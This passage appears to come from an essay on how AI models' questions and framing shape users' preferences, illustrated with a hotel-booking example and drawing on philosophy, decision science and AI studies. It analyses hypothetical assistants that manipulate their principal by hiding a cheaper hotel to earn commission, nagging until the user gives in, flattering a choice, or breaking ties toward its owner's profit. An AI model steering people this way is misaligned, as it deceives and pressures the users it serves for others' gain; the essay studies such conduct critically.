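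Critics of Moran have pointed out another difference between intention and belief. The neighbours either own a dog or they don't, but both hotels may be worth choosing, so weighing the reasons may not tell the principal which one they intend to book. They also have to decide. People can even decide against their own judgment, like a smoker who thinks they ought to quit but intends to carry on. Vierkant (2015), in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, says philosophers commonly assume that acquiring an intention requires settling a question of what to do. If that is right, the undecided principal has no earlier, truer intention for the assistant's question to displace. But when the reasons don't settle the choice, the wording of the question can easily determine which option the principal picks.

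Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why people need to settle such matters. Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, which people leave incomplete and fill in as they go. Someone who intends to stay near the venue doesn't reconsider without a new reason, works out what else they need to do, and rules out whatever conflicts with the plan. They might agree to a breakfast meeting at eight and not bother with a tram pass. If they waited until all their preferences were complete, they couldn't make these arrangements in time for the conference.

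This also helps distinguish an intention from an answer given only to dismiss the question, since someone who plans nothing around their answer may not have formed an intention yet. But the stability that makes plans useful also makes people slower to reconsider a decision that began badly. Bratman did not think people can create a reason to do something just by intending to do it, so a principal whom an assistant has led into a poor choice doesn't improve it by sticking to it.

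Charles Taylor argued in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that putting a desire into words changes it, because the way people describe what they want is part of how they want it. He imagines a man struggling with his weight who sees the struggle as a matter of dignity. Someone then persuades him to see it as a question of which course brings more satisfaction, and he comes to experience the struggle differently. Taylor also thought descriptions can distort a desire, so not every description will do. A principal choosing a hotel who gets from "somewhere near" to "I want to be rested for my talk" may have understood their wish better, which is different from simply reporting it or inventing it. If the assistant suggested the phrase, though, they may have adopted it because it fitted or just because it was available. This matters less when choosing a hotel than when deciding whether to look after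 a parent at home. Taylor was mainly concerned with what people find worthy or shameful, and he used choosing between two holidays as an example of a simpler kind of choice, in which people only have to notice which option appeals to them more.

Moran, Bratman and Taylor give good reasons to think an intention isn't suspect merely because it began with a question, but they don't settle which questions help a person decide and which take the decision away.

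### Three ways to the same hotel

Suppose the principal leans towards the $190 hotel but hasn't settled on it. Three different assistants could each bring them to say "the near one":

- The tram warning. The assistant points out that the conference dinner ends at midnight, after the last tram, and asks which hotel they would like.
- The commission list. The assistant offers three hotels that pay its provider, including the near one at $310, and leaves out a $260 hotel on the same street that doesn't.
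- The repeated question. The principal says "the cheap one", and the assistant asks whether they are sure. It asks again an hour later, and again that evening, until they give in.

Most people would call the tram warning help and object to the other two. A good criterion should explain why.

### Openness and reasoning

One proposal is that influence is legitimate if it is open and works through the person's reasoning. Influence that fails this test is often called manipulation, which philosophers usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, describes several attempts to define it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Others define it as trickery that leaves someone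 with a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or too much attention on something that matters little. Still others include pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. These definitions give different verdicts on the three assistants:

| Definition of manipulation | Tram warning | Commission list | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
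| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if nobody discloses the commission | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if the principal takes the list to be complete | Only if they wrongly infer that something is the matter with their answer |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Yes |

The tram warning does well, but a true statement can still be part of a manipulative pattern. The encyclopedia's entry notes that even accurate nutrition labels may push shoppers to think about health rather than taste. An assistant that always mentions the drawbacks of cheap hotels, but never those of expensive ones, could steer people without saying anything false or irrelevant. Someone would need to see many of its conversations to judge the pattern.

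Disclosure doesn't fully fix the problem with a list limited to hotels that pay commission. A notice saying "We show partner hotels only" discloses the influence, but the person still can't consider a $260 hotel they have never heard of. In the experiment with the two Murakami novels, the shopping assistant also swayed people who had recognised its attempt to influence them.

The repeated question is a problem for any definition of manipulation that relies on secrecy, because everyone notices nagging. According to Robert Noggle, such pressure works by getting people to act against their own judgment. Michael Cholbi suggests that worn-down resistance can leave people with intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Both explanations fit the principal who gives in, but not an assistant that asks again because the price has changed. An assistant that returns each time with another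 sound argument falls between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a similar example, a person who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made it clear they are unwelcome. That seems excessive but not manipulative.

Every question has some frame, and an assistant may have to mention either walking or savings first. This doesn't entitle it to choose whichever will produce the booking it prefers. The entry makes a similar point about a crowded subway carriage, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. However, a ban on all non-rational influence would go too far, since it would cover graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

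Many definitions of manipulation also depend on what the influencer intends. Micha Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's the most significant such account. These accounts are hard to apply to an assistant whose training merely favoured certain wordings, because it may have no plan to influence anyone. Michael Klenk's account fits better. He thinks a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. A developer who keeps whichever wording gets the most bookings, without checking whether it helps people see what is at stake, is careless in this way.

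Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, so even if the principal slept better in the near hotel, that wouldn't by itself excuse the nagging.

### Endorsement on reflection

Another approach depends less on how an intention began than on what the person thinks of it now. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people act of their own free will when they are moved by a desire that they want to be moved by. This suggests that the intention in the hotel example belongs to the principal if they endorse it on reflection. The idea is attractive because other people shape so much of what anyone wants. Someone who came to love opera through their partner can still regard that love as their own.

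But reflection can be shaped too. In the choice-blindness experiments, people sincerely defended choices they had never made, and students choosing between two jobs came to think better of the one they picked. In the model of Banchio and colleagues, the user whom the assistant steers never comes to regret an answer. If a researcher asked all three principals about their booking a minute later, all three might endorse it. Moran describes another way this can happen, in which someone who takes pride in an attitude holds on to it for the sake of the pride and loses touch with the reasons that made it sensible. An assistant that replies "Great choice, you clearly value your time" gives the principal such a motive for staying with the near hotel.

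John Christman proposed a stricter test in 1991, based on whether people would have resisted the process that led to a desire if they had paid attention to it. The principal who learned about the last tram would probably be grateful. The one who chose from the commission list would probably object after hearing about the $260 hotel, although some people might not care. The one who gave in to the repeated question already knows how it happened and may well resent it.

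Christman's test therefore separates the cases much as most people would, but its result depends on how someone describes the process to the principal. "We chose from hotels we work with" will get a different reaction from "We hid a cheaper hotel from you". The result also depends on the principal's character, since a very trusting person might endorse anything and a proud one might reject good advice because they hate to admit they had forgotten the dinner.

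Something always influences how a person reflects, but the assistant has less influence under some conditions. If the principal still approves of the booking a week later, with a full list of hotels in front of them and after talking to a colleague, that is better evidence that the intention is their own than a click on "Yes, I'm happy with this".

### Whether the answer would survive other questions

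Perhaps an intention is the principal's own if they would have reached it whichever reasonable way the assistant had asked. The principal with the bad knee easily meets this condition. "Ways of asking that shape the answer less, and what they cost" covers a formal version of this idea.

An undecided principal fails the criterion, which is a serious difficulty for it, because many of the intentions that Moran's and Bratman's accounts were meant to explain would then not count as the person's own. For example, a walker with two equally good paths home might take the left one because a friend happened to mention it first. The walker would have gone right if the friend had mentioned the right one first, but nobody else decided for them. Rewording a question can show whether the wording determined the answer, but a changed answer doesn't show that someone else made the decision.

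Without the warning about the last tram, the principal would have chosen the cheap hotel. But removing the warning changes what they know as well as how the assistant asks. A fair comparison would use two questions that both mention the last tram, one starting with the price and the other with the walk.

The commission list could pass by accident. However the assistant rewords its question about the three hotels, the principal may pick the near one every time because no wording mentions the hotel left off the list. To detect this problem, "other ways of asking" has to include other lists. Likewise, if every booking service asks about price and distance and none asks about noise, an answer may stay the same under all the usual questions only because they all leave out noise.

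In the case of the repeated question, the principal had already given a different answer to the same words. That change is not necessarily a failure, because people also change their answers after more time to think, and the later answer may be the better one. But this assistant offered nothing new and stopped asking as soon as it got the answer it was seeking, which counts against it.

### Comparison with a fair process

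One could compare an assistant's influence with that of a procedure people already regard as fair, instead of examining each answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this for political opinions. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. A random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their opinions again. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that this is a good way to change one's mind about them.

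Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. The researchers measured everyone's views on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

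About 44% of those who discussed a poll topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the questions about American policy and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in these conversations too, and chance would not easily explain the association in either set of questions. The control group showed no clear association, but it was much smaller, so an association would have been harder to detect.

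The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but it hardly changed in the conversations. The overall spread of opinion, which had shrunk in the polls, grew slightly in the conversations, though this growth wasn't clearly different from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

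The evidence is about average opinions on public policy, so we can infer little from it about whether any one participant changed their mind for good reasons. An assistant that pushed some people too far one way and others too far the other could still match the polls on average. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a later account for the Cosmos Institute, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that models might move people in the "right" direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and they don't consider a perfect match ideal. They would use the benchmark as a warning when the match is absent or negative.

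The polls have weaknesses too. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, the results go out of date, and a well-informed model might sometimes influence people for the better by departing from those results. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one at a time.

A developer could approximate a deliberative poll on hotel choice by giving a random group of principals a full list, an independent travel adviser and an evening to think, then comparing their bookings with those of people who used the assistant. If 40% of the first group and 65% of the second booked hotels that pay commission, the gap would show the commission list's influence, even if every user was happy with their room. Hewitt and colleagues consider differences that materially benefit the model's maker especially concerning.

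The tram warning does what good briefing materials do. The repeated question also partly resembles a deliberative poll, in which people answer the same question more than once. But a poll's organisers decide in advance when to ask, give people something to think about in between, and record the second answer whatever it is.

### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should make influence on preferences a central part of alignment. They say that people have preferences at several levels, from passing wants to lasting values, and that all of these change over time and are formed partly through interaction. Asking about a preference is therefore already an intervention, and giving people what they say they want is not enough to show that a system respects them.

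Their model extends the approach of Carroll and colleagues. At each step t, the state consists of the world x, the person's preferences θ and their beliefs b. The next state depends on the present one, on the system's action a, and on m, the way it presents information, frames options and asks questions:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

Kanwal and Tran separate a from m so that designers and institutions can take responsibility for the form of the interaction. A designer who restricts the assistant to hotels that pay has made a choice about m. The separation is less clear when the model itself writes the question and the options, as it does with tools like Claude's.

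They propose five constraints on what a system may do while trying to serve someone:

- It should not create lasting conflict between the person's wants, goals and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end.
- The system should not change their preferences too much or too fast, compared with a baseline.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
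- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The endorsement constraint has the weakness already described, because the system may have shaped the preferences that do the judging. The limit on change is meant to contain this. If π is the system's way of acting and π₀ is the baseline, the limit at each step is

d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]) ≤ δ

where d measures distance, E is an average and δ is the largest shift allowed. A second limit applies to the total over time.

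The size of an influence is a poor guide to its fairness, though. The tram warning may change the principal's preference more than anything else an assistant could say, while the repeated question may hardly change it and only get them to give in. The size also depends on the baseline. The warning is a large influence compared with silence, but no influence compared with a competent travel agent, who would also have mentioned the last tram. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary in this way and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education.

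Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss influences that cancel out. An assistant that picks at random between talking about walking and savings could move the principal's preference by a point in one direction or the other in every conversation, yet the average shift would be zero.

The other constraints fill some of these gaps. If the principal believes the commission list is complete, the assistant has made their beliefs less accurate. The repeated question adds no false belief, but the principal may well not endorse what happened, at least once their irritation has turned to regret. For a principal who is truly undecided, keeping options open might mean booking a room they can cancel.

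Kanwal and Tran present this as a starting point, leaving open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They accept that other constraints would also be reasonable, and note that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. Whoever fills in these details gains some control over how people's wishes develop, much like the developer who picks the standard question in Armstrong and colleagues' remedy. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. An assistant that books one room would then need few safeguards, while one that has planned the same person's travel for ten years would need many more, even if it asks the same questions.

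## Ways of asking that shape the answer less, and what they cost

An assistant that offers two hotels has to mention one of them first. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, make the same point about a cafeteria whose customers take more of the dishes they reach first. Its director has to put something at the front of the line. She could pick the order that would make customers best off, a random order, the order that would make them most obese, or the one that gives them what they would choose on their own. Often she can't follow the last option, though it sounds the most respectful, because what customers would choose depends on the order.

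Requiring everyone to choose also affects the outcome. An employer can avoid setting a default for pension saving by requiring each employee to say yes or no, but some employees would rather not decide. More employees join under this requirement than when they have to opt in, but fewer than when the employer enrols them automatically.

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that planners should steer people towards whatever will make them better off, while leaving them free to choose something else. Their cafeteria example doesn't fully support this conclusion, because some forms of a question affect the answer less than others, and nobody has to pick a form for its effect. They doubt that anyone would advocate a random order, which is reasonable for a cafeteria director who knows that salad is healthier than cake. But an assistant often doesn't know which hotel would suit an undecided principal better,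 and the assistant's owner may earn more from one of them, so there is a case for listing the hotels in random order.

The influence also has limits. Sunstein and Thaler accept that no wording would lead most people to save 99% of their income. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, a reply to Thaler and Sunstein's later book *Nudge*, treats several apparent biases as sensible responses to cues in how someone presents a choice. If that is right, avoiding false cues, such as listing a hotel first for no reason, should matter more to an assistant than removing every cue.

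### Changing the question

An open question, such as "What matters to you in a hotel for this trip?", contains no middle option, decoy or starting price to influence the answer. The drawback is that people forget some of what matters to them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which participants facing decisions that mattered to them left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. They rated the ones they had missed almost as important as the ones they had thought of. A principal who answers "near the venue and not too expensive" may therefore care just as much about sleeping well. People also overlook options. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) found that people came up with fewer than half of the possibilities when these weren't obvious.

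Or they may start to care about a quiet room only when they see it on a list and it sounds sensible. Bond and colleagues treat the missing objectives as ones that people already had. The high importance ratings don't settle this, because people gave them after seeing the list.

Some prompts suggest less than a full list does. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested several in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*. People thought of more objectives when they were given category names, or when they were warned that they had missed important objectives and challenged to do better. Neither prompt lowered the quality of their objectives. Sample objectives and a challenge without the warning helped less. An assistant could therefore ask its open question and then add, "People often leave out something important here. Is there anything about sleep, work or changes of plan?" This still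 directs the principal's attention to particular topics, but it doesn't suggest an answer.

Open questions about money are not much better than yes-or-no ones. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, describes a large survey on preserving wilderness in which neither format made people pay much attention to how many areas they were paying to protect. People who named their own figure offered 57% more to protect 57 areas than to protect one. When others said yes or no to a set amount, their answers implied only 34% more for the 57 areas, and a higher value for one area than for three.

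If the assistant does list options, it can state their drawbacks as well as their attractions, as in "$310 and across the street, or $190 and 25 minutes away by tram." The question then gives the price and distance of both hotels, so it doesn't favour saving money or being close by leaving out the other. The nearest evidence is DeKay's experiment, in which complete descriptions weakened but did not eliminate the effect of gain and loss wording. Full descriptions take longer to read, and someone still has to decide which features to include. They may also favour middling options, if people avoid the option with the most obvious drawback.

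Explaining the subject first helps people who can't yet answer. In the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues, an explanation was usually enough for participants to state a preference. But an explanation can easily turn into advice. *Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject*, a 2026 project in experimental economics, measures how often this happens when a chatbot explains the rules of an experiment. Participants compare a sure sum of money with a set of 100 boxes, some of which are empty. The chatbot may explain how the boxes pay out, but it must not recommend a choice, work out what the boxes are worth or misstate a rule. The words "risk" and "expected value" also count as advice, because the written instructions leave them out.

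To test the chatbot, the researchers had language models play five kinds of difficult participant for fifteen messages each, and had other models score more than 40,000 of its replies. In the simplest design, the smallest of three versions of GPT-5.4 slipped into advice in about 2.6% of replies, the middle one in 0.7% and the largest in 0.3%. About a third of conversations with the smallest version contained some advice, compared with less than a tenth with the middle one. Extra steps that sorted questions or checked replies mostly didn't help, and often made things worse by repeating the forbidden request. The chatbot slipped least with participants who openly asked what to choose, and most with those who kept asking for worked examples.

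These rates may be too low, because the strictest check covered only replies that a simpler check had flagged, and the researchers have not yet tested the chatbot with people. Hotels would also be harder, because the chatbot in the experiment has written rules to follow, while no document lists what a fair explanation of two hotels should contain. The help this chatbot withholds, such as working out how two options compare, is often what a principal wants from an assistant.

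Unlike the other methods, varying the order of the options leaves the influence of order in place but stops anyone from using it to favor a particular option. Suppose that 60% of undecided principals pick whichever hotel comes first. An assistant that always lists the near hotel first will book it for 60% of them, and one that shuffles the list will book it for 50%. But each principal still sees only one order, and at least a fifth of them would have answered differently if they had seen the other. For this to work, the software that displays the options should do the shuffling, not the model, which could choose the order most likely to get a booking. Shuffling two hotels causes little trouble, but a shuffled list of ten is harder to read than one sorted by price.

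The assistant can also tell the principal that the matter seems undecided: "You haven't said how you weigh price against distance, and either hotel would be a reasonable choice." This counters the false impression, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein warned about, that a person asked for a view must already have one. The evidence for this approach is indirect. In a 2010 study by Bond and colleagues, people searched their minds better when someone told them that something was missing. But the Murakami experiment showed that awareness doesn't always protect people. The message will also irritate a principal who has already decided, and it could make them doubt a good decision.

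Finally, the assistant can let the principal choose how to be asked. One person might want a short list, another a recommendation, and a third no questions about anything under $50. Ellis and Huang found that people often pick the less accurate method. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) raises a logical difficulty too: a choice between ways of choosing has a frame of its own, and justifying it by a further choice only repeats the problem. The practical case for letting the principal choose is stronger. If they settle the format in January, before any trip is in view, the assistant can't pick a format in March to steer them toward a particular hotel.

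### Counting only what holds in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel were looking for a way to judge what is better for people whose choices conflict. Their rule counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on the list. Write X for the list of options, d for the frame, and C(X, d) for whatever the person would choose from that list in that frame. G is the set of all combinations of list and frame that count as evidence. Then

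x P* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

In words, the person unambiguously chooses x over y.

Add a third hotel to the running example, 35 minutes away by tram at $290 a night, and call it the outer hotel. Suppose the assistant could observe what the principal would choose from every list in two frames:

| Hotels on offer | Question mentions walking | Question mentions savings |
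|---|---|---|
| Near or cheap | Near | Cheap |
| Near or outer | Near | Near |
| Cheap or outer | Cheap | Cheap |
| All three | Near | Cheap |

The principal never chooses the outer hotel when either of the others is available, so both count as better than it, and the assistant can drop it without asking. Dropping it also makes the remaining question fairer, because the outer hotel is a decoy for the cheap one. It is farther away and more expensive than the cheap hotel, but slightly less expensive than the near one. The principal's choice between the near and cheap hotels depends on how the question is framed, so the rule ranks neither above the other, and an assistant that follows it can't claim to know which one the principal prefers.

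The same reasoning works with amounts of money. Suppose the most a principal says they would pay to be near the venue varies from $70 to $130 a night, depending on how they are asked. They would always choose the near hotel if it cost $50 more than the cheap one, and always choose the cheap one if it cost $150 more. At the actual difference of $120, their choice depends on the question. The more consistent their answers are, the fewer bookings fall in the range where the question matters. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as inconsistencies shrink to zero, their rule comes to agree with ordinary economics.

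The rule also handles circular preferences. Suppose the principal who preferred hotel A to B, B to C and C to A picks A when they see all three. They then never choose B when A is available, and never choose C when B is available, so A is the only one of the three that no other hotel beats. They would still take C over A if offered only those two, so the rule leaves that pair unresolved. Bernheim and Rangel prove that "better" in their sense can never run in a circle, as long as choices from every finite list count as evidence.

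If a person chooses an option in a situation that counts as evidence, the rule also treats that option as an acceptable choice from the list they had. Of all the rules that do this, it ranks the most pairs of options.

The hard part is deciding which frames count. If all of them do, someone can probably find a wording strange enough to reverse almost any answer, and Bernheim and Rangel concede that choice might become "essentially useless as a normative guide". They propose excluding situations in which people misunderstand their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Stepping out does not show that the visitors wanted to be hit by a car. Similarly, a principal who picks the cheap hotel because they mistakenly think the trams run all night has not shown that they prefer it. To exclude that answer, a developer needs evidence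 about what the principal knew, which is easier to check than what they truly want. But this removes only some conflicts. A principal can understand both hotels perfectly and still say yes when asked about walking and yes when asked about saving $120.

An assistant also can't fill in the whole table by asking. Eight questions about one room would be tiring, and the early answers would affect the later ones. It could ask once and predict the rest, as the language models in Pilli and Nallur's experiments did with mixed accuracy, but a wrong prediction could lead it to treat an answer that depends on the wording as firm. Comparing principals who received different wordings is more reliable, but it shows how many answers change, not whose.

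### What to do with the remainder

An economist can follow Bernheim and Rangel's advice "to live with whatever ambiguity remains", but an assistant still has to book a room. Their rule gives it no reason to prefer one of the remaining hotels, so a dishonest assistant could book whichever pays more commission and correctly point out that the principal would have chosen it in some frame. The assistant therefore has to break the tie in a way that doesn't depend on what it or its owner would like.

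Sometimes a fact can settle the matter when another question about preferences would not. If the calendar shows a talk at eight in the morning or a dinner that ends after the last tram, the principal may find the choice easy however the question is framed. If no such fact is available, the assistant can say that it couldn't tell, give one reason for each hotel and leave the decision to the principal. The principal may well go with whichever reason comes first, but they will know that they are making a decision and won't mistake their answer for a fact the assistant has discovered about them.

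A principal who doesn't want to be bothered could set a rule for ties in advance, such as taking the cheaper hotel. This crude rule will sometimes pick the wrong hotel, but the assistant can't bend it to suit a particular booking. Booking a refundable room at a higher rate lets the principal postpone the choice until they know more. In each case, the assistant should be careful about what it records. "Undecided between price and distance; took the near hotel in March after a question about walking" is a less convenient note than "prefers hotels near the venue", but with it the assistant won't treat one uncertain answer as a standing preference.

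### Building a preference on purpose

For decisions that matter more than choosing a hotel, people can work out the rest with help. Decision analysts have spent decades helping people and organisations do this for difficult choices. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that someone who asks people to value a clean lake should work like an architect rather than an archaeologist, because people have no existing price to uncover. The task is to help them build a value they can defend.

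They doubt that people already have a price in mind, partly because of an experiment on how serious people consider deaths from various causes. One group said how many times more or less serious each death was than a $1 million loss to society, and another group did the same with a $10,000 loss. Their answers were almost the same. A death from alcohol averaged 0.91 times the standard loss in one group and 0.89 times in the other, and the two groups' averages for 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94. Yet the dollar values these answers implied differed by a factor of 100. People had a firm idea of how serious the deaths were relative to one another, but no idea of their value in dollars.

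Gregory and colleagues therefore propose to build up the value in steps, using a method called multiattribute utility theory. The analyst first asks the people affected which features matter, then has them score each feature from 0 to 100 over a stated range and say how much each range counts compared with the others. A formula combines the scores, and the analyst varies the weights to see whether the result changes. For the two hotels, it might look like this:

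| Feature | Weight | Near hotel | Cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, from $310 to $190 | 40% | 0 | 100 |
| Journey, from 25 minutes to none | 35% | 100 | 0 |
| Quiet at night | 25% | 40 | 80 |
| Weighted total | | 45 | 60 |

The cheap hotel scores 15 points higher, but the two would tie if the principal moved 7.5 percentage points of weight from price to the journey. A principal who sees this learns that the decision depends on one judgment they may not be sure of, which they couldn't have learned from "near" or "cheap".

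The analyst also checks that the weights are consistent. If someone says that one change is twice as good as a second, and the second is four times as good as a third, the first should be eight times as good as the third. If the answers conflict, the analyst asks the person to reconsider. Baron reports that supporters of the method believe such conflicts disappear once people consider them, but he also reviews evidence that people adjust their weights too little when the range they are weighing changes. For example, the principal might give the journey a weight of 35% whether the tram takes 25 minutes or five. A check can also introduce a new frame. The near hotel costs $120 a night more and saves 50 minutes a day, so the assistant could truthfully ask, "That comes to $144 an hour. Is your time worth that?" The question would lead someone who had been thinking about sleep to think about wages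 instead.

Baron still thinks there is something to measure. In his view, people have ultimate standards for judging how things turn out, and often construct an answer because they lack information about how those standards apply. For example, someone can care about wild animals without knowing what an oil spill does to sea otters. If he is right, helping a principal picture their mornings at each hotel brings the answer closer to what they already valued. Gregory and colleagues are less hopeful about finding an existing value, at least in dollars, but recommend much the same procedure.

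In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extend the comparison with architecture by calling for a "building code", guidelines against common faults in how people construct preferences. They note that the right code depends on whether the aim is to predict or to design. An assistant that predicts a principal's clicks perfectly may be very bad at helping them choose. To predict what a principal will click on tonight, a developer should ask the way the booking page does, including its faults. To help the principal settle on a hotel they will still approve of next week, the assistant should slow them down and show them what they have left out.

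*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* takes a first step towards such a code by training people in the method and having them practise on a familiar decision before the real one. The training was meant to stop them from giving too much weight to whichever feature seems most important, and they appeared not to do so. But the test involved only two people, both managers of oyster habitats.

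Gregory and colleagues admit that their method, like every other, affects the values people express. But it leaves a record that lets anyone see which features were included, who weighted them and how much the total depends on each. An answer like "the near one" shows none of this. The method also takes a lot of time. In their plan, an analyst takes up to ten groups of three to seven people through the entire process, which makes sense for a decision such as how to respond to a factory polluting a lake. An assistant could eliminate almost all of the analyst's work, but not the principal's. Few people want to assign weights before booking a room, though they might before choosing between two treatments or two jobs.

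### Guessing, or showing a draft

To avoid these drawbacks, an assistant might book a hotel without asking, or present a finished itinerary for the principal to correct. Both save the principal effort, but a guess or draft that stands unless the principal objects works like a default.

Retirement saving shows that people can keep a guess someone else made for them even when they would have chosen differently. Sunstein and Thaler describe employers who began enrolling new staff automatically at a contribution of 3% of pay. In one study, enrolment rose from 49% to 86%, and most employees stayed at 3%, although fewer than 1% of those hired before the change had picked that rate. As a forecast of what employees would have chosen, 3% was almost always wrong, but a developer who judged it by how many people left it unchanged would have thought it excellent. People are probably less likely to stick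 with an assistant's draft itinerary, because changing a pension takes more effort than answering a message.

When people choose something complicated that they rarely think about, an assistant that knows what similar people chose may still serve them better by guessing than by asking. In another study that Sunstein and Thaler cite, employees compared the likely retirement income from three unlabelled investment portfolios, including their own and one that matched their colleagues' median choices. Only 20% preferred their own. Before guessing this way, though, an assistant needs some evidence that the similar people were glad of their choices.

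A draft, unlike a question or a silent guess, lets the principal see what they would be getting. They notice that the near hotel means a 6 a.m. flight, or that the whole trip comes to $1,900. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people read a recommendation for longer when no questions had come first, though they also had more to correct. Two drafts may be better still, because seeing the totals side by side kept Tversky and Kahneman's participants from choosing the worse combination of gambles. An assistant could likewise present one complete trip with the near hotel and another with the cheap hotel and a direct flight. That takes more work than asking a question, and the assistant still decides which two trips to show.

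A draft also shows the principal less than a question would about the alternatives they turn down by accepting it. The question "Near or cheap?" shows that there are at least two options, while an itinerary shows only one, and a confirmed booking may not suggest there was a choice at all. An assistant that guesses can partly fix this by mentioning the alternative: "I booked the hotel across the street at $310. There was one at $190, 25 minutes away by tram, and you can switch free of charge until Friday."
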